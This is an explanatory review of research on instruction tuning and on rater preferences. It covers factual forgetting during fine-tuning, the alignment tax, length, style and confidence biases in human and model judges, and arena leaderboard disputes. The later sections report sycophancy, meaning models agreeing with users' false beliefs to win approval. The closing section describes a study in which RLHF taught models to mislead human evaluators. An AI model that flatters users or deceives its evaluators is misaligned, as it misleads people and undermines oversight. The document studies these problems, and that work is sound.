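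$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \, \frac{\tau^2}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}\left(p^{\text{teacher}}_j \,\|\, p^{\text{student}}_j\right)$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual SFT loss. The second term compares the two models' probabilities for every possible token at each of the $n$ positions in the training text. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they become more different. The temperature $\tau$ sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the comparison, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers used $\tau = 0.5$, which sharpens the probabilities, and $\lambda = 1$.

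A model can learn a new answer under this penalty. Suppose, as an invented example, that for Bergadena the teacher gives Italy 60%, Spain 30% and Greece 10%, while the training answer is Greece. Ordinary SFT pushes Greece toward 100% and has no term that limits how the other answers' probabilities change. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\tau = 1$, the combined loss is lowest when the student's probabilities are the average of the teacher's and the training answer's (100% Greece), which gives Greece 55%, Italy 30% and Spain 15%. The student has learned the fact, since Greece is now its top answer, and Italy is still twice as likely as Spain.

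The penalty appears to protect old facts by preserving those relative probabilities. It worked about as well as the full version when the researchers applied it only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position, but it did nothing when they applied it to 76 random tokens. Penalties on changes to the weights protected the withheld facts much less, and strengthening those penalties mainly stopped the model from learning.

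With self-distillation, accuracy on the withheld facts ended about 2 points below its peak instead of 15, and the student learned nearly as many new facts as with standard SFT. For the two larger models, the penalty reduced forgetting by about 80%.

Fine-tuning that preserves a model's existing facts may still harm its other abilities. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) trained three small instruction-tuned models on short answers containing new facts. The models' average score on five general benchmarks fell by 28.1 points, largely because they had begun to answer everything briefly. Their median response on a test of instruction following shrank from 190 words to 20. With a similar penalty applied to the new-fact answers, the average score still fell by 20.6 points. When Shi and colleagues instead applied the penalty to the original models' own responses to general instructions,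 the score fell by only 2.4 points, and the models learned the new facts about as well. MMLU scores, which they calculated from the probabilities of the answer options, hardly changed under any of these methods, so the damage would not have been visible from MMLU alone.

### Preference and accuracy in the same experiment

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the effect also appears with ordinary instruction data, which isn't a list of facts with half chosen to be unknown. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions with chatbot-written responses, and measured two outcomes.

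To measure factual accuracy, the researchers had a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, find the Alpaca examples that contained facts and turn those facts into short questions. They withheld some of the questions for testing and kept the 229 that the base model could reliably answer. To measure preference, they had Llama compare the tuned model's responses to 200 AlpacaEval instructions with reference responses. The preferred rate counts each tie as half a win.

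| Model | Preferred rate on AlpacaEval | Withheld facts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Standard SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Standard SFT made the model's responses considerably more appealing to the judge but left it slightly worse at recalling facts it had known. Accuracy rose to 86.9% after the third pass through the data, then fell to 80.3% after the fourth and 79.5% after the fifth. The early rise probably came from learning to answer in the expected form, as it did with the plain facts.

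The preferred rates column is from the fourth pass, which Kaplan and colleagues chose because the judge liked standard SFT and self-distillation best at that point, while the accuracy column is from the end of the fifth. This matters little for standard SFT, because its accuracy had already dropped by the fourth pass. A developer who picks a version of a model by preference can therefore end up with a less accurate one. The standard SFT version the judge liked best answered about 184 of the 229 questions correctly, while the version from one pass earlier answered about 199.

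Some of these differences are too small to rely on. The final standard SFT model got only about six fewer questions right than the base model, which could easily be chance. The 7.4-point fall is larger, at 17 questions, but it starts from the highest of 18 measurements across three training runs, and choosing the highest exaggerates any fall that follows. When the researchers repeated the preference test on the base model, it scored between 37.8% and 39.8%. The gain of almost 12 points from standard SFT is much larger than that variation. The further 1.8 points from self-distillation are not a clear improvement, but they suggest that protecting recall did not greatly reduce preference.

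The Alpaca experiment also doesn't establish that new facts caused the fall. In the controlled experiment, removing the unknown facts made the effect disappear, but the researchers ran no such comparison with Alpaca. The two methods that protected facts in the controlled experiment also did better with Alpaca, which is consistent with new facts being the cause, but both methods would also limit other kinds of damage.

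No one checked the facts in the responses that the judge preferred. The accuracy figures come from separate short questions, so we can't tell from them whether the more appealing responses contained more errors. The judge was a model whose biases may differ from people's, and the model being tested was small by current standards. The definition of hallucination also includes only false answers about facts the model could recall before tuning, and excludes false answers to questions it never knew how to answer.

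## Task datasets tested on users' own requests

Wei and colleagues tested FLAN on research datasets, where a program can check the answers. Ouyang and colleagues trained a model on FLAN's tuning data and tested it on requests that OpenAI's customers had written for their own purposes, with people judging the responses. Their 2022 experiment used models that are now obsolete, but it compares training on task datasets with training on written demonstrations, using the same base model and the same requests.

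### GPT-3 tuned on tasks or on demonstrations

Ouyang and colleagues tuned one version of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on FLAN data and another on the data behind T0, using about 900,000 examples for each. They trained a third version on contractors' demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and used it as the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) baseline. InstructGPT had preference training in addition to training on demonstrations.

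The comparison was fair to the task datasets in one respect, because the researchers tried several training runs on them and kept the versions that scored highest on their reward model, which predicts raters' preferences. For FLAN, that score leveled off after the first 400,000 examples, so more of the same data would probably not have helped.

Raters then compared responses to requests from customers whose prompts were not in the training data. Against the SFT baseline, the T0 version won 26.8% of comparisons, the FLAN version 29.8% and InstructGPT 73.4%. In direct comparisons, raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. The paper's introduction calls the task-tuned versions "slightly worse" than the SFT baseline, which seems to understate the gap, since they lost about 70% of their comparisons with it.

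Tuning on tasks helped somewhat. Raters scored both task-tuned versions higher than plain GPT-3 on a scale of 1 to 7. But even with some 900,000 training examples, these versions scored only about the same as an untuned GPT-3 with a good few-shot prompt. That prompt came from a contest in which two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best one.

### How much was due to the data?

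The 78% and 79% figures reflect differences in both data and preference training between InstructGPT and the task-tuned versions. The SFT baseline is the fairer comparison because, like the task-tuned versions, it learned only by copying responses. The baseline beat the FLAN version about 70% of the time, and InstructGPT beat the baseline 73% of the time. Replacing task data with demonstrations therefore seems to have mattered about as much on these requests as adding preference training.

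The demonstrations still had an advantage in this comparison. Many of their prompts came from the same source as the test requests, a web page where customers tried out early InstructGPT models. The researchers who instructed the raters also guided the contractors who wrote the demonstrations. Raters who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the others did, so the taste of a few contractors can't explain the main result. But the experiment compares general task data with data collected for these particular requests, and the FLAN version might have done better on other tasks, such as exam questions.

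The raters' judgments also only partly measure what customers wanted, because the raters had not written the requests. The customers themselves came largely from a waitlist that had begun with OpenAI employees. For the final comparisons, the researchers told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness, so an answer should have lost if the rater recognized it as false.

Raters liked the task-tuned models less, but the experiment does not show whether those models were more or less accurate. The users' requests had no answer key, and the published benchmark scores do not cover the FLAN and T0 versions.

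### Accuracy lost in preference training

Ouyang and colleagues published benchmark scores for GPT-3, the SFT baseline and two preference-trained versions. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and the French test measures translation into English. A higher score is better on every benchmark.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | Preference training | Preference training with web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
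| SQuADv2, zero-shot | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2, few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag, zero-shot | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| French, few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

SFT alone cost almost 12 points on DROP, but the loss vanished when the prompt included worked examples. DROP gives credit for word overlap with a short reference answer, so the SFT model may have known the answers and phrased them at too great a length. Preference training did more lasting damage. Even with examples, it left the model 7.5 points below GPT-3 on DROP and almost 18 below on SQuADv2. (The preference-trained versions began from a more lightly tuned SFT model than the one in the table, so the columns are not strictly successive stages.)

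The remedy, shown in the last column, was to keep training the model on ordinary text while it learned from preferences. The model maximizes

$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\phi(z)\right]$$

The first part is the usual preference training, where $x$ is a customer's request, $y$ is the model's response and $r$ is the reward model's score. The fraction compares the response's probability under the model in training, $\pi_\phi$, with its probability under the SFT model that training started from, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for diverging from that SFT model. The second part, weighted by $\gamma$, rewards the model for predicting $z$, text from GPT-3's original training data. InstructGPT used $\gamma = 27.8$, and setting $\gamma$ to zero gives the version without this remedy.

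A stronger penalty for drifting did not do the same job. Ouyang and colleagues penalized a 1.3-billion-parameter model for drifting from the original GPT-3 and raised $\beta$ to 100 times its usual value. The reward fell sharply, and the reading scores never fully recovered. One likely reason the scores did not recover is that the formula applies the penalty only to responses to customers' requests, so it does not directly limit how the model handles other text.

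Adding the web text restored most of the accuracy the model had lost and barely changed raters' preferences. At least in this case, then, the model didn't need to lose that much accuracy to produce responses that raters liked.

Researchers call such losses an "alignment tax", and *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) still describes them as "widely observed". Their size depends on the method. In the same work, both open models tested scored higher on all six academic benchmarks with a modified form of DPO than with the original. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) describes the loss under another variant of DPO as task-selective. The effect was also uneven for Tülu 3, whose math improved after preference training while its factual recall stayed level.

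### Fewer inventions and more hedging

On closed-domain tasks, where the response should contain only information from a supplied text, raters found invented content in 41% of GPT-3's responses and 21% of InstructGPT's. This is a large improvement in faithfulness to a source, but it is weak evidence about the accuracy of facts recalled from memory. Such tasks (summaries, questions about a supplied text and extraction) also made up less than 9% of customers' requests.

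The main evidence on recalled facts comes from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The paper's introduction says that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but its results section reports "small but significant" improvements. The automatic scores, which show the percentage of answers that were both true and informative, explain part of this difference.

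| Prompt | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six example questions and answers | 25.1 | 27.1 | 68.9 |
| Instruction to avoid myths and decline when unsure | 22.6 | 25.7 | 49.4 |
| Both | 24.2 | 20.6 | 31.5 |

InstructGPT scores 2.7 times as high as GPT-3 with the first prompt and 1.3 times as high with the last, and "about twice" is a fair average. "Small but significant" refers to human judgments, which may have shown a smaller gain than the automatic scores.

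Supervised tuning contributed almost nothing to this gain. With the combined prompt, the SFT model's share of true answers nearly doubled, from 43.8% to 85.2%, but fewer of its answers were both true and informative. The increase came mostly from declining to answer, which TruthfulQA counts as true. The improvement in answers that were both true and informative came with preference training, which also lowered the reading scores.

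Ouyang and colleagues picked examples to illustrate mistakes. In one, the models were asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. GPT-3 wrote that the pumpkin is a strong magnet and the ball will bounce off, while InstructGPT wrote that nobody can accurately predict the outcome, then listed several possibilities. The researchers suspect that InstructGPT learned to hedge because they had told raters to reward humility. In another example, InstructGPT was asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. It accepted the premise and offered theories, probably because few of its training prompts contained a false assumption.

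### Task data mixed with chat data

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Instruction Mixture for Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, tuned two Llama 2 models on mixtures of three datasets and measured their benchmark accuracy and chat quality. They took 20,000 examples from each dataset: Alpaca's general instructions, CodeAlpaca's programming requests, and P3, the collection of reworded research tasks used to train T0. The benchmark column below gives the average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests. For the chat column, GPT-4 graded responses to 1,180 prompts on eight qualities, on a scale of 0 to 100.

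| Tuning data | 7B, benchmarks | 7B, chat | 13B, benchmarks | 13B, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6 | Not graded | 58.8 | Not graded |
| P3 | 58.2 | 45.8 | 61.1 | 47.8 |
| Alpaca | 56.9 | 60.6 | 61.0 | 64.0 |
| P3 and Alpaca | 56.9 | 58.2 | 61.0 | 61.0 |

The smaller model was 1.2 points more accurate with P3 than with Alpaca, and the larger one was barely more accurate, but both scored about 15 points or more lower on chat quality. Adding P3 to Alpaca lowered the chat scores by 2 to 3 points and raised average accuracy by only 0.03 points for the smaller model and 0.01 for the larger, which Wang and colleagues count as a gain on the benchmarks. P3 raised accuracy more, by 1.0 and 1.5 points, when they added it to a mixture of Alpaca and CodeAlpaca.

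GPT-4 gave the 7-billion-parameter model almost the same grade for logical correctness whether it was tuned on P3 (47.2) or Alpaca (47.6), but the P3 version scored much lower for completeness (29.0 against 48.0) and readability (64.4 against 88.0). It also scored 15 points lower for factuality. It may have made more false statements, or its short answers may have contained fewer facts to credit. Nobody checked the grades against an answer key.

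A model judged these responses, and the prompts were a test set, so the study can't replace Ouyang and colleagues' human comparison. But it avoids one problem with that comparison, because Alpaca had no special connection to the test requests. The general instructions still produced much better chat responses than the task data. The mixture also recovered most of the lost quality, which supports the later practice of including some task data alongside many other kinds of data.

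### The requests that task datasets leave out

Ouyang and colleagues gave two reasons why FLAN and T0 performed poorly. First, task datasets favor work that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering, but this made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Second, research datasets rarely contain a wide range of the inputs that real users care about.

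The win rates are consistent with the first explanation but don't prove it. If the FLAN version had matched the SFT baseline on classification and question-answering requests, winning half of those comparisons, it would have needed to win only about 25% of the others to reach its overall 29.8%. Separate win rates for each kind of request would show whether that happened. The variety explanation has support from FLAN's own experiments, in which adding new kinds of tasks tended to improve performance on unfamiliar ones.

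The form of the answer is probably another reason. One of the paper's sample requests is for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. A model that has learned to respond with a label or a phrase has had little training in writing such a list, however much it knows about careers. The low completeness scores for P3 also suggest this.

### What people ask for now

In 2022, most customers of OpenAI's API were developers and early enthusiasts. ChatGPT's users are much more numerous and varied. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used a model to classify messages from about 1.1 million conversations on consumer plans, and found that the share of each topic changed considerably in a year.

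| Topic | July 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help | 12% | 5% |
| Images and other media | 2% | 7% |

"Seeking information" covers facts that should be the same for everyone, such as the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon. "Practical guidance" covers answers fitted to the person, such as a training plan for a particular runner. It includes tutoring, which accounts for about 10% of all messages. About two thirds of "Writing" is work on text that the user supplies, such as editing, translating or summarizing.

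The same three topics still lead, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), with images and other media now at 7.8%. The exact shares are less certain, because two 2026 papers that compare their own samples with OpenAI's global data give different figures for writing, 21.5% and 28.1%. OpenAI's figures also leave out business accounts and its coding product Codex, so they probably understate technical work, as OpenAI notes in *Signals individual data* (2026).

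The mix of requests can be very different in other samples. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) classified 37,845 Australian conversations from WildChat, whose users get free access to a chatbot in return for sharing their chats. About 75% of these conversations asked the model to produce something, compared with about 40% in OpenAI's global data, and practical guidance was half as common as in OpenAI's data. If the rest of WildChat resembles the Australian part, models trained on it, such as Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, learn from a different mix of real requests than ChatGPT receives.

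### Does the coverage argument still hold?

The argument that task datasets cover the wrong subjects is weaker than it was. Questions with a single factual answer may now make up around a quarter of ChatGPT messages, compared with 15% for all question answering in the InstructGPT data. The comparison is rough because the categories differ, but information seeking also grew by 10 percentage points within Chatterji and colleagues' figures. Much practical guidance, such as chemistry tutoring, depends on facts too. Information seeking and practical guidance together account for over half of all messages, so factual correctness matters for a large part of what people ask.

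Task datasets still differ from these requests in form. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) compared climate questions in benchmarks with those people ask chatbots. The benchmarks focus on science and fact lookup, whereas users want practical knowledge in structured explanations.

Personal details widen the mismatch. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 paid online workers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. One of the researchers read 400 of the conversations in which people mainly shared feelings or experiences, and almost all contained a request. One user listed symptoms before asking what a newly prescribed medicine does. A quiz dataset might contain a question about that medicine, but the user needs an answer that also accounts for the symptoms.

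Some common requests hardly resemble quiz questions. Reviewing someone's work is among the most frequent uses of AI, according to the University of Sydney's *What are people actually doing with AI?*, which draws on a survey of Danish workers and more than four million prompts to Anthropic's Claude. The researchers found no existing benchmark that tests it. It is also hard to cover in task datasets, because a comment on the tone of a report has no single correct answer to train toward.

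The need for variety seems to have grown. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that within six months of signing up, people double the number of kinds of task they have tried. More than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English. InstructGPT's training data was over 96% English, so even the demonstrations that beat FLAN and T0 in 2022 would cover today's requests poorly.

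## What human raters reward

A win rate compares two models, such as InstructGPT and a version of GPT-3 tuned on FLAN data. Ranking dozens of models requires combining many such comparisons, and the result depends on what raters reward. Raters reward correct answers when they recognize them, but they also reward length, confidence and agreement with their own views, which are easier to see than correctness.

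### Turning votes into a ranking

Public rankings usually give each model one score, much like a chess player's rating. Under the Elo formula, the probability that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their scores, $R_A$ and $R_B$:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Two models with equal scores each win half the time. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time, because $1/(1 + 10^{-0.25}) \approx 0.64$, and one with a 400-point lead wins about 91%. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change these win rates, so a score is meaningful only relative to other models' scores.

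Chess federations adjust players' ratings after each game. A released model normally stays the same from one vote to the next, so a leaderboard can instead use all the votes at once to find the scores that make the recorded results most probable. Small leads may still be due to chance. If two equally good models are compared 1,000 times, the standard error of the measured gap between their scores is about 11 points.

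A single score also hides differences in what voters want. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, had GPT-4o infer the reasons behind 18,319 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking site, and ranked the models separately for each reason. GPT-4 ranked first overall but third for conciseness, where GPT-3.5 ranked first. Google's PaLM 2 ranked sixth overall and fourteenth for conciseness.

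### Arenas and automatic judges

On Chatbot Arena, visitors type their own requests, read responses from two models, and vote for the better one. The site does not check whether the winning response is true, and visitors may not check before voting.

The French government runs a similar arena to collect French-language votes. Its description, *compar:IA* (2026), warns that voters may favor longer, more confident or more conversational responses, or ones with more emojis, even when the information is no better. The opening of a response may also influence them too much, and faster models may seem more reliable.

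Automatic evaluations use a language model instead of human voters, which is cheaper and faster. In AlpacaEval, the model compares pairs of responses. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores each response from 1 to 10 over 80 two-turn conversations. The *MT-Bench* data page from AIMS, a Stanford lab, collects these scores for 34 chat models.

Automatic judges share many of people's biases. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for bias toward length, attractive formatting, confident wording, agreement with the user, and apparent majority support. *AudioJudge* (2025) examined pairs of spoken responses that people had rated as ties, where one response was at least five tokens longer. Every judge tested favored the longer response.

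Automated judges can also disagree with people. In an example from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), human evaluators preferred a response with specific technical details, while models trained to predict human preferences scored a vague one that listed broad topics higher. Training on such a model's judgments could therefore make responses vaguer than people want.

### Correcting for length and style

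One way to correct a ranking for style is to add it to the formula. If $d$ is the difference in style between two responses, such as how much longer A's is, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B + w d)/400}}$$

The fit uses the votes to estimate both the models' scores and $w$, the number of points that each unit of style is worth. Suppose A beats B 64% of the time, which is a lead of 100 points, and the fit attributes 60 of those points to A's longer responses. The corrected lead is 40 points, so A would win about 56% of the time if the responses were equally long.

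In 2024, Chatbot Arena introduced a correction for response length and for formatting such as headings, lists and bold text. AlpacaEval has a version that corrects for length.

A style correction can remove too much or too little. A longer response may win because it contains a useful explanation, and the formula may then treat the benefit of that explanation as an effect of length. The correction also does not adjust for unmeasured features, such as a confident tone. Because it involves no fact-checking, a style-corrected ranking will not account for errors that voters consistently miss.

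### Disputes over arena rankings

In April 2025, Meta promoted its new model Llama 4 Maverick with a Chatbot Arena score that put it in second place. The score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one Meta released. The arena's operators said Meta should have made this clearer, and they changed their rules. The released version later ranked far lower.

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper from the same month, reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the arena before that release. It argued that private testing and unequal access to the arena's data favored a few large companies. The operators disputed parts of the analysis and said that other developers could test several variants too.

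Testing many variants can raise a score in two ways. The developer may find the variant that voters like best, whether or not its answers are more accurate. The best result may also be partly luck. If ten variants are equally good and each score has a standard error of 11 points, the highest score will be about 17 points too high on average. New votes on the released model would gradually correct for luck, but they would not remove an advantage that came from tuning for the voters' taste.

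### Models that copied ChatGPT's style

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested how much raters' approval could rise without a gain in accuracy. They tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA base models on ChatGPT responses. The data included about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 responses from a research collection and 10,000 examples from public chat servers.

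In a blind comparison, 71 crowd workers judged pairs of responses to 255 new prompts, one from ChatGPT and one from an imitation model. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. The workers rated about 70% of the imitation model's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

The 70% figure includes ties, so the imitation did not necessarily win 70% of the comparisons. If raters called 40% of comparisons a tie, two equally good models would each score 70%. Even so, the result was remarkable for a model with 13 billion parameters, and the researchers wrote that the quality of the responses initially surprised them.

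The results on Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, were very different. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the key.

| Tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Copied conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

Tuning on the broad set of conversations lowered both models' benchmark scores. Tuning on 6,000 question-and-answer pairs, which ChatGPT wrote after seeing a few sample questions from the benchmark, brought the larger model close to ChatGPT's score of 31. Adding more copied conversations did not improve the models' test scores, and crowd workers' ratings soon leveled off. Larger base models got higher test scores and higher ratings.

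The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned LLaMA model also used one 13% of the time and the most heavily tuned model 81%, close to the 83% for ChatGPT answering a second time. The share of responses with an authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, an imitation model explained a machine-learning method with an overview, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was completely wrong.

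Gudibande and colleagues conclude that crowd workers without expertise or much time can miss factual errors. This is plausible, but the experiment did not measure it directly. The workers judged responses to one set of prompts, and the accuracy scores came from a different set, so the results don't show how many of the preferred responses were false.

The scoring rule may also exaggerate both changes in accuracy, because it gives no credit for a correct answer in a full sentence, and the 6,000 training pairs taught the models to answer in a few words.

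### Better test scores, fewer wins

Wang and colleagues compared a dozen tuning datasets and found that training on chatbot conversations improved accuracy on some tests. ShareGPT data raised the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model's MMLU score by 7 points, whereas Gudibande and colleagues saw no improvement on MMLU from similar data. The prompts may explain the difference, since only Gudibande and colleagues included worked examples, which help an untuned model.

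Both studies found that preference judgments were a poor guide to differences in accuracy. Of all the datasets Wang and colleagues tested, FLAN's task data gave the highest MMLU score and the lowest win rate. Against the same opponent, the model trained on FLAN won 3.2% of comparisons and the model trained on ShareGPT won 70.5%. Under the Elo formula, these win rates put the two models about 740 points apart, so the FLAN model would win only about 1% of direct comparisons with the ShareGPT model.

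So a model tuned on task data can become more accurate on tests and still lose to one tuned on chatbot data in raters' comparisons, even when the chatbot data added little accuracy or reduced it. Ouyang and colleagues had already found that raters preferred InstructGPT to versions tuned on task data. Chatbot data did, however, improve results on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, where the ShareGPT version scored 60.0%, compared with 33.4% for the FLAN version and 23.6% for the untuned model.

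Wang and colleagues' comparison of two models shows how misleading a win rate can be. They tuned the larger model on a mixture of data made by people, including FLAN, and the smaller one on the same mixture plus data from OpenAI's models.

| Model | MMLU | Grade-school math | Win rate, judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, with chatbot data | 44.8 | 25.0 | 48.6 |
| 65 billion parameters, without it | 60.4 | 60.0 | 43.4 |

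The larger model was far more accurate but won fewer comparisons. Wang and colleagues also asked 18 researchers and university students whether each response was acceptable, meaning it answered the request and had no significant errors or repetition. The larger model did better by that standard.

Asking raters whether a response is acceptable may work better than asking which response they prefer, or people may have been better judges than GPT-4. The experiment changed both the judge and the question, so it cannot separate these explanations. Across the 13-billion-parameter models, GPT-4's win rates correlated at 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in a response. The human judgments otherwise largely agreed with the benchmarks and GPT-4, favoring a larger model over a smaller one with the same tuning data, and ChatGPT over both.

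### Length and apparent factuality

People say they want accurate answers. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what people said they wanted with what they rewarded, using data that other researchers collected in late 2023. The 1,396 participants first rated, from 0 to 100, how important various qualities were to them. Being "factual and informative" averaged 88.7, just below being helpful at 89.6.

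Participants then wrote their own prompts and rated responses to each from up to four models on a scale of 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues compared responses to the same prompt and adjusted for which model had written them. Of the twelve features they measured, length had the strongest link to the ratings. A response one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher. Scores were also 3.69 points higher for relevance to the prompt and 1.93 points higher for lists and headings, but 2.14 points lower for refusals and disclaimers.

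Longer responses also seemed more factual and informative to participants. The density of numbers and names, a rough measure of how much specific information a response contained, had almost no link to that impression. Nobody checked whether the responses were true, so these results do not show that length misled participants. The survey also combined "factual" and "informative" in one question, and a longer response may well be more informative.

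Length also poorly predicts which response a person will prefer in a single comparison. When participants compared two responses from the same model later in the conversations, the link between length and rating shrank to 1.84 points. A formula using all the measured features picked the preferred response in only 54.8% of those pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The median response in the original comparisons had 57 words, so people may react differently to today's much longer answers. Even in 2023, participants who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings.

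The length difference between preferred and rejected responses varies in other datasets. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that the preferred responses in its data were only about 2.87 words longer on average than the rejected ones. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of answers to clinical cases, the preferred responses were systematically longer and tended to score worse on safety-related criteria. The pattern held for both short and long case descriptions.

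### Confident wording

Length and quality are hard to separate by observing existing responses. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* reports an experiment in which researchers varied the tone of responses by telling several models to write either cautiously or authoritatively. The crowd workers who judged the responses did not see these instructions.

To check whether the models made more mistakes in one tone than in the other, the researchers carefully examined 300 responses for each type of error and compared their counts with the crowd workers'. Crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the response sounded confident. They reported more errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Cautious responses tended to be shorter and to contain fewer claims that could be wrong.

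The researchers knew the aim of the experiment, so their counts are not perfectly neutral. But the study provides stronger evidence about tone than a simple comparison of ratings would. The paper also includes such comparisons, with a correlation of 0.68 between confidence and overall quality. That correlation alone could mean that better responses sound more confident, or that responses seem better because they sound confident.

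In a separate part of the study, one group of crowd workers marked errors in 900 responses and another rated the responses' overall quality. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Workers agreed less often about factual errors than about refusals, which take no research to spot.

Workers' general impression of a response also affected how factual they judged it to be. When the researchers paired a response with the wrong request, workers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, even though its accuracy had not changed.

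### Agreement and warmth

In this research, sycophancy means seeking people's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user's false belief. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its causes in 15,000 comparisons that developers had collected for preference training. They used GPT-4 to label how the two responses in each comparison differed on 23 features, then used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected people's choices.

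Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of raters' preferences, though no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred, and it conflicts with matching the user's beliefs only when those beliefs are wrong.

Sharma and colleagues tested crowd workers' preferences using 266 misconceptions. In each case, a user stated a false belief, and the workers chose between a response that explained the error and one that persuasively agreed with it. The workers could not search the web or use other tools to check facts. They tended to prefer the truthful response, but less reliably for harder misconceptions.

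This test was demanding because the researchers had selected each sycophantic response from 4,096 attempts to be as convincing as possible. But it may have been too easy in another way, because the workers did not hold the false beliefs themselves, and someone who does might welcome the correction less.

Explaining a correction can also make it more likely to be preferred. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic response above the truthful one 95% of the time when the truthful one only stated the correction. When the truthful response also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, though for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response still scored higher 45% of the time.

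Sycophancy has sources other than preference training. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found that instruction tuning made Google's PaLM models agree more with users' opinions. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, and that some forms of sycophancy increased during that training.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human preferences, including votes from Chatbot Arena. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The paper concludes that such data can reward agreement in some circumstances but does not uniformly teach flattery. Those circumstances can still matter in practice, as OpenAI found in 2025 when it withdrew a GPT-4o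 update that had made the model too agreeable.

A warm tone may also make people more willing to accept false answers. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six difficult factual questions and let them use a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Some people saw neutral answers, while others saw the same answers rewritten with emojis, emotional words and openings such as "Amazing question!"

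When the chatbot was wrong, participants' odds of agreeing with it were about twice as high for the warm version, after adjusting for trust in chatbots and other factors. This evidence is modest, because the estimate was only just statistically significant and warmth had no clear effect on how many questions participants got right. The effect on agreement was almost as large when the chatbot was right, though not quite significant, so warmth may make people more likely to agree with a chatbot whether or not it is right. The study measured agreement, and people might not have rated the warm version more highly.

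### When training rewards approval

If raters miss certain errors, a model trained on their approval may learn to make errors that are harder to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and never instructed the models to mislead anyone.

In the main task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers to a question about it, and wrote an argument for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained one version with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes and another with one based on people's judgments of similar arguments. They then gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to decide which answer was correct.

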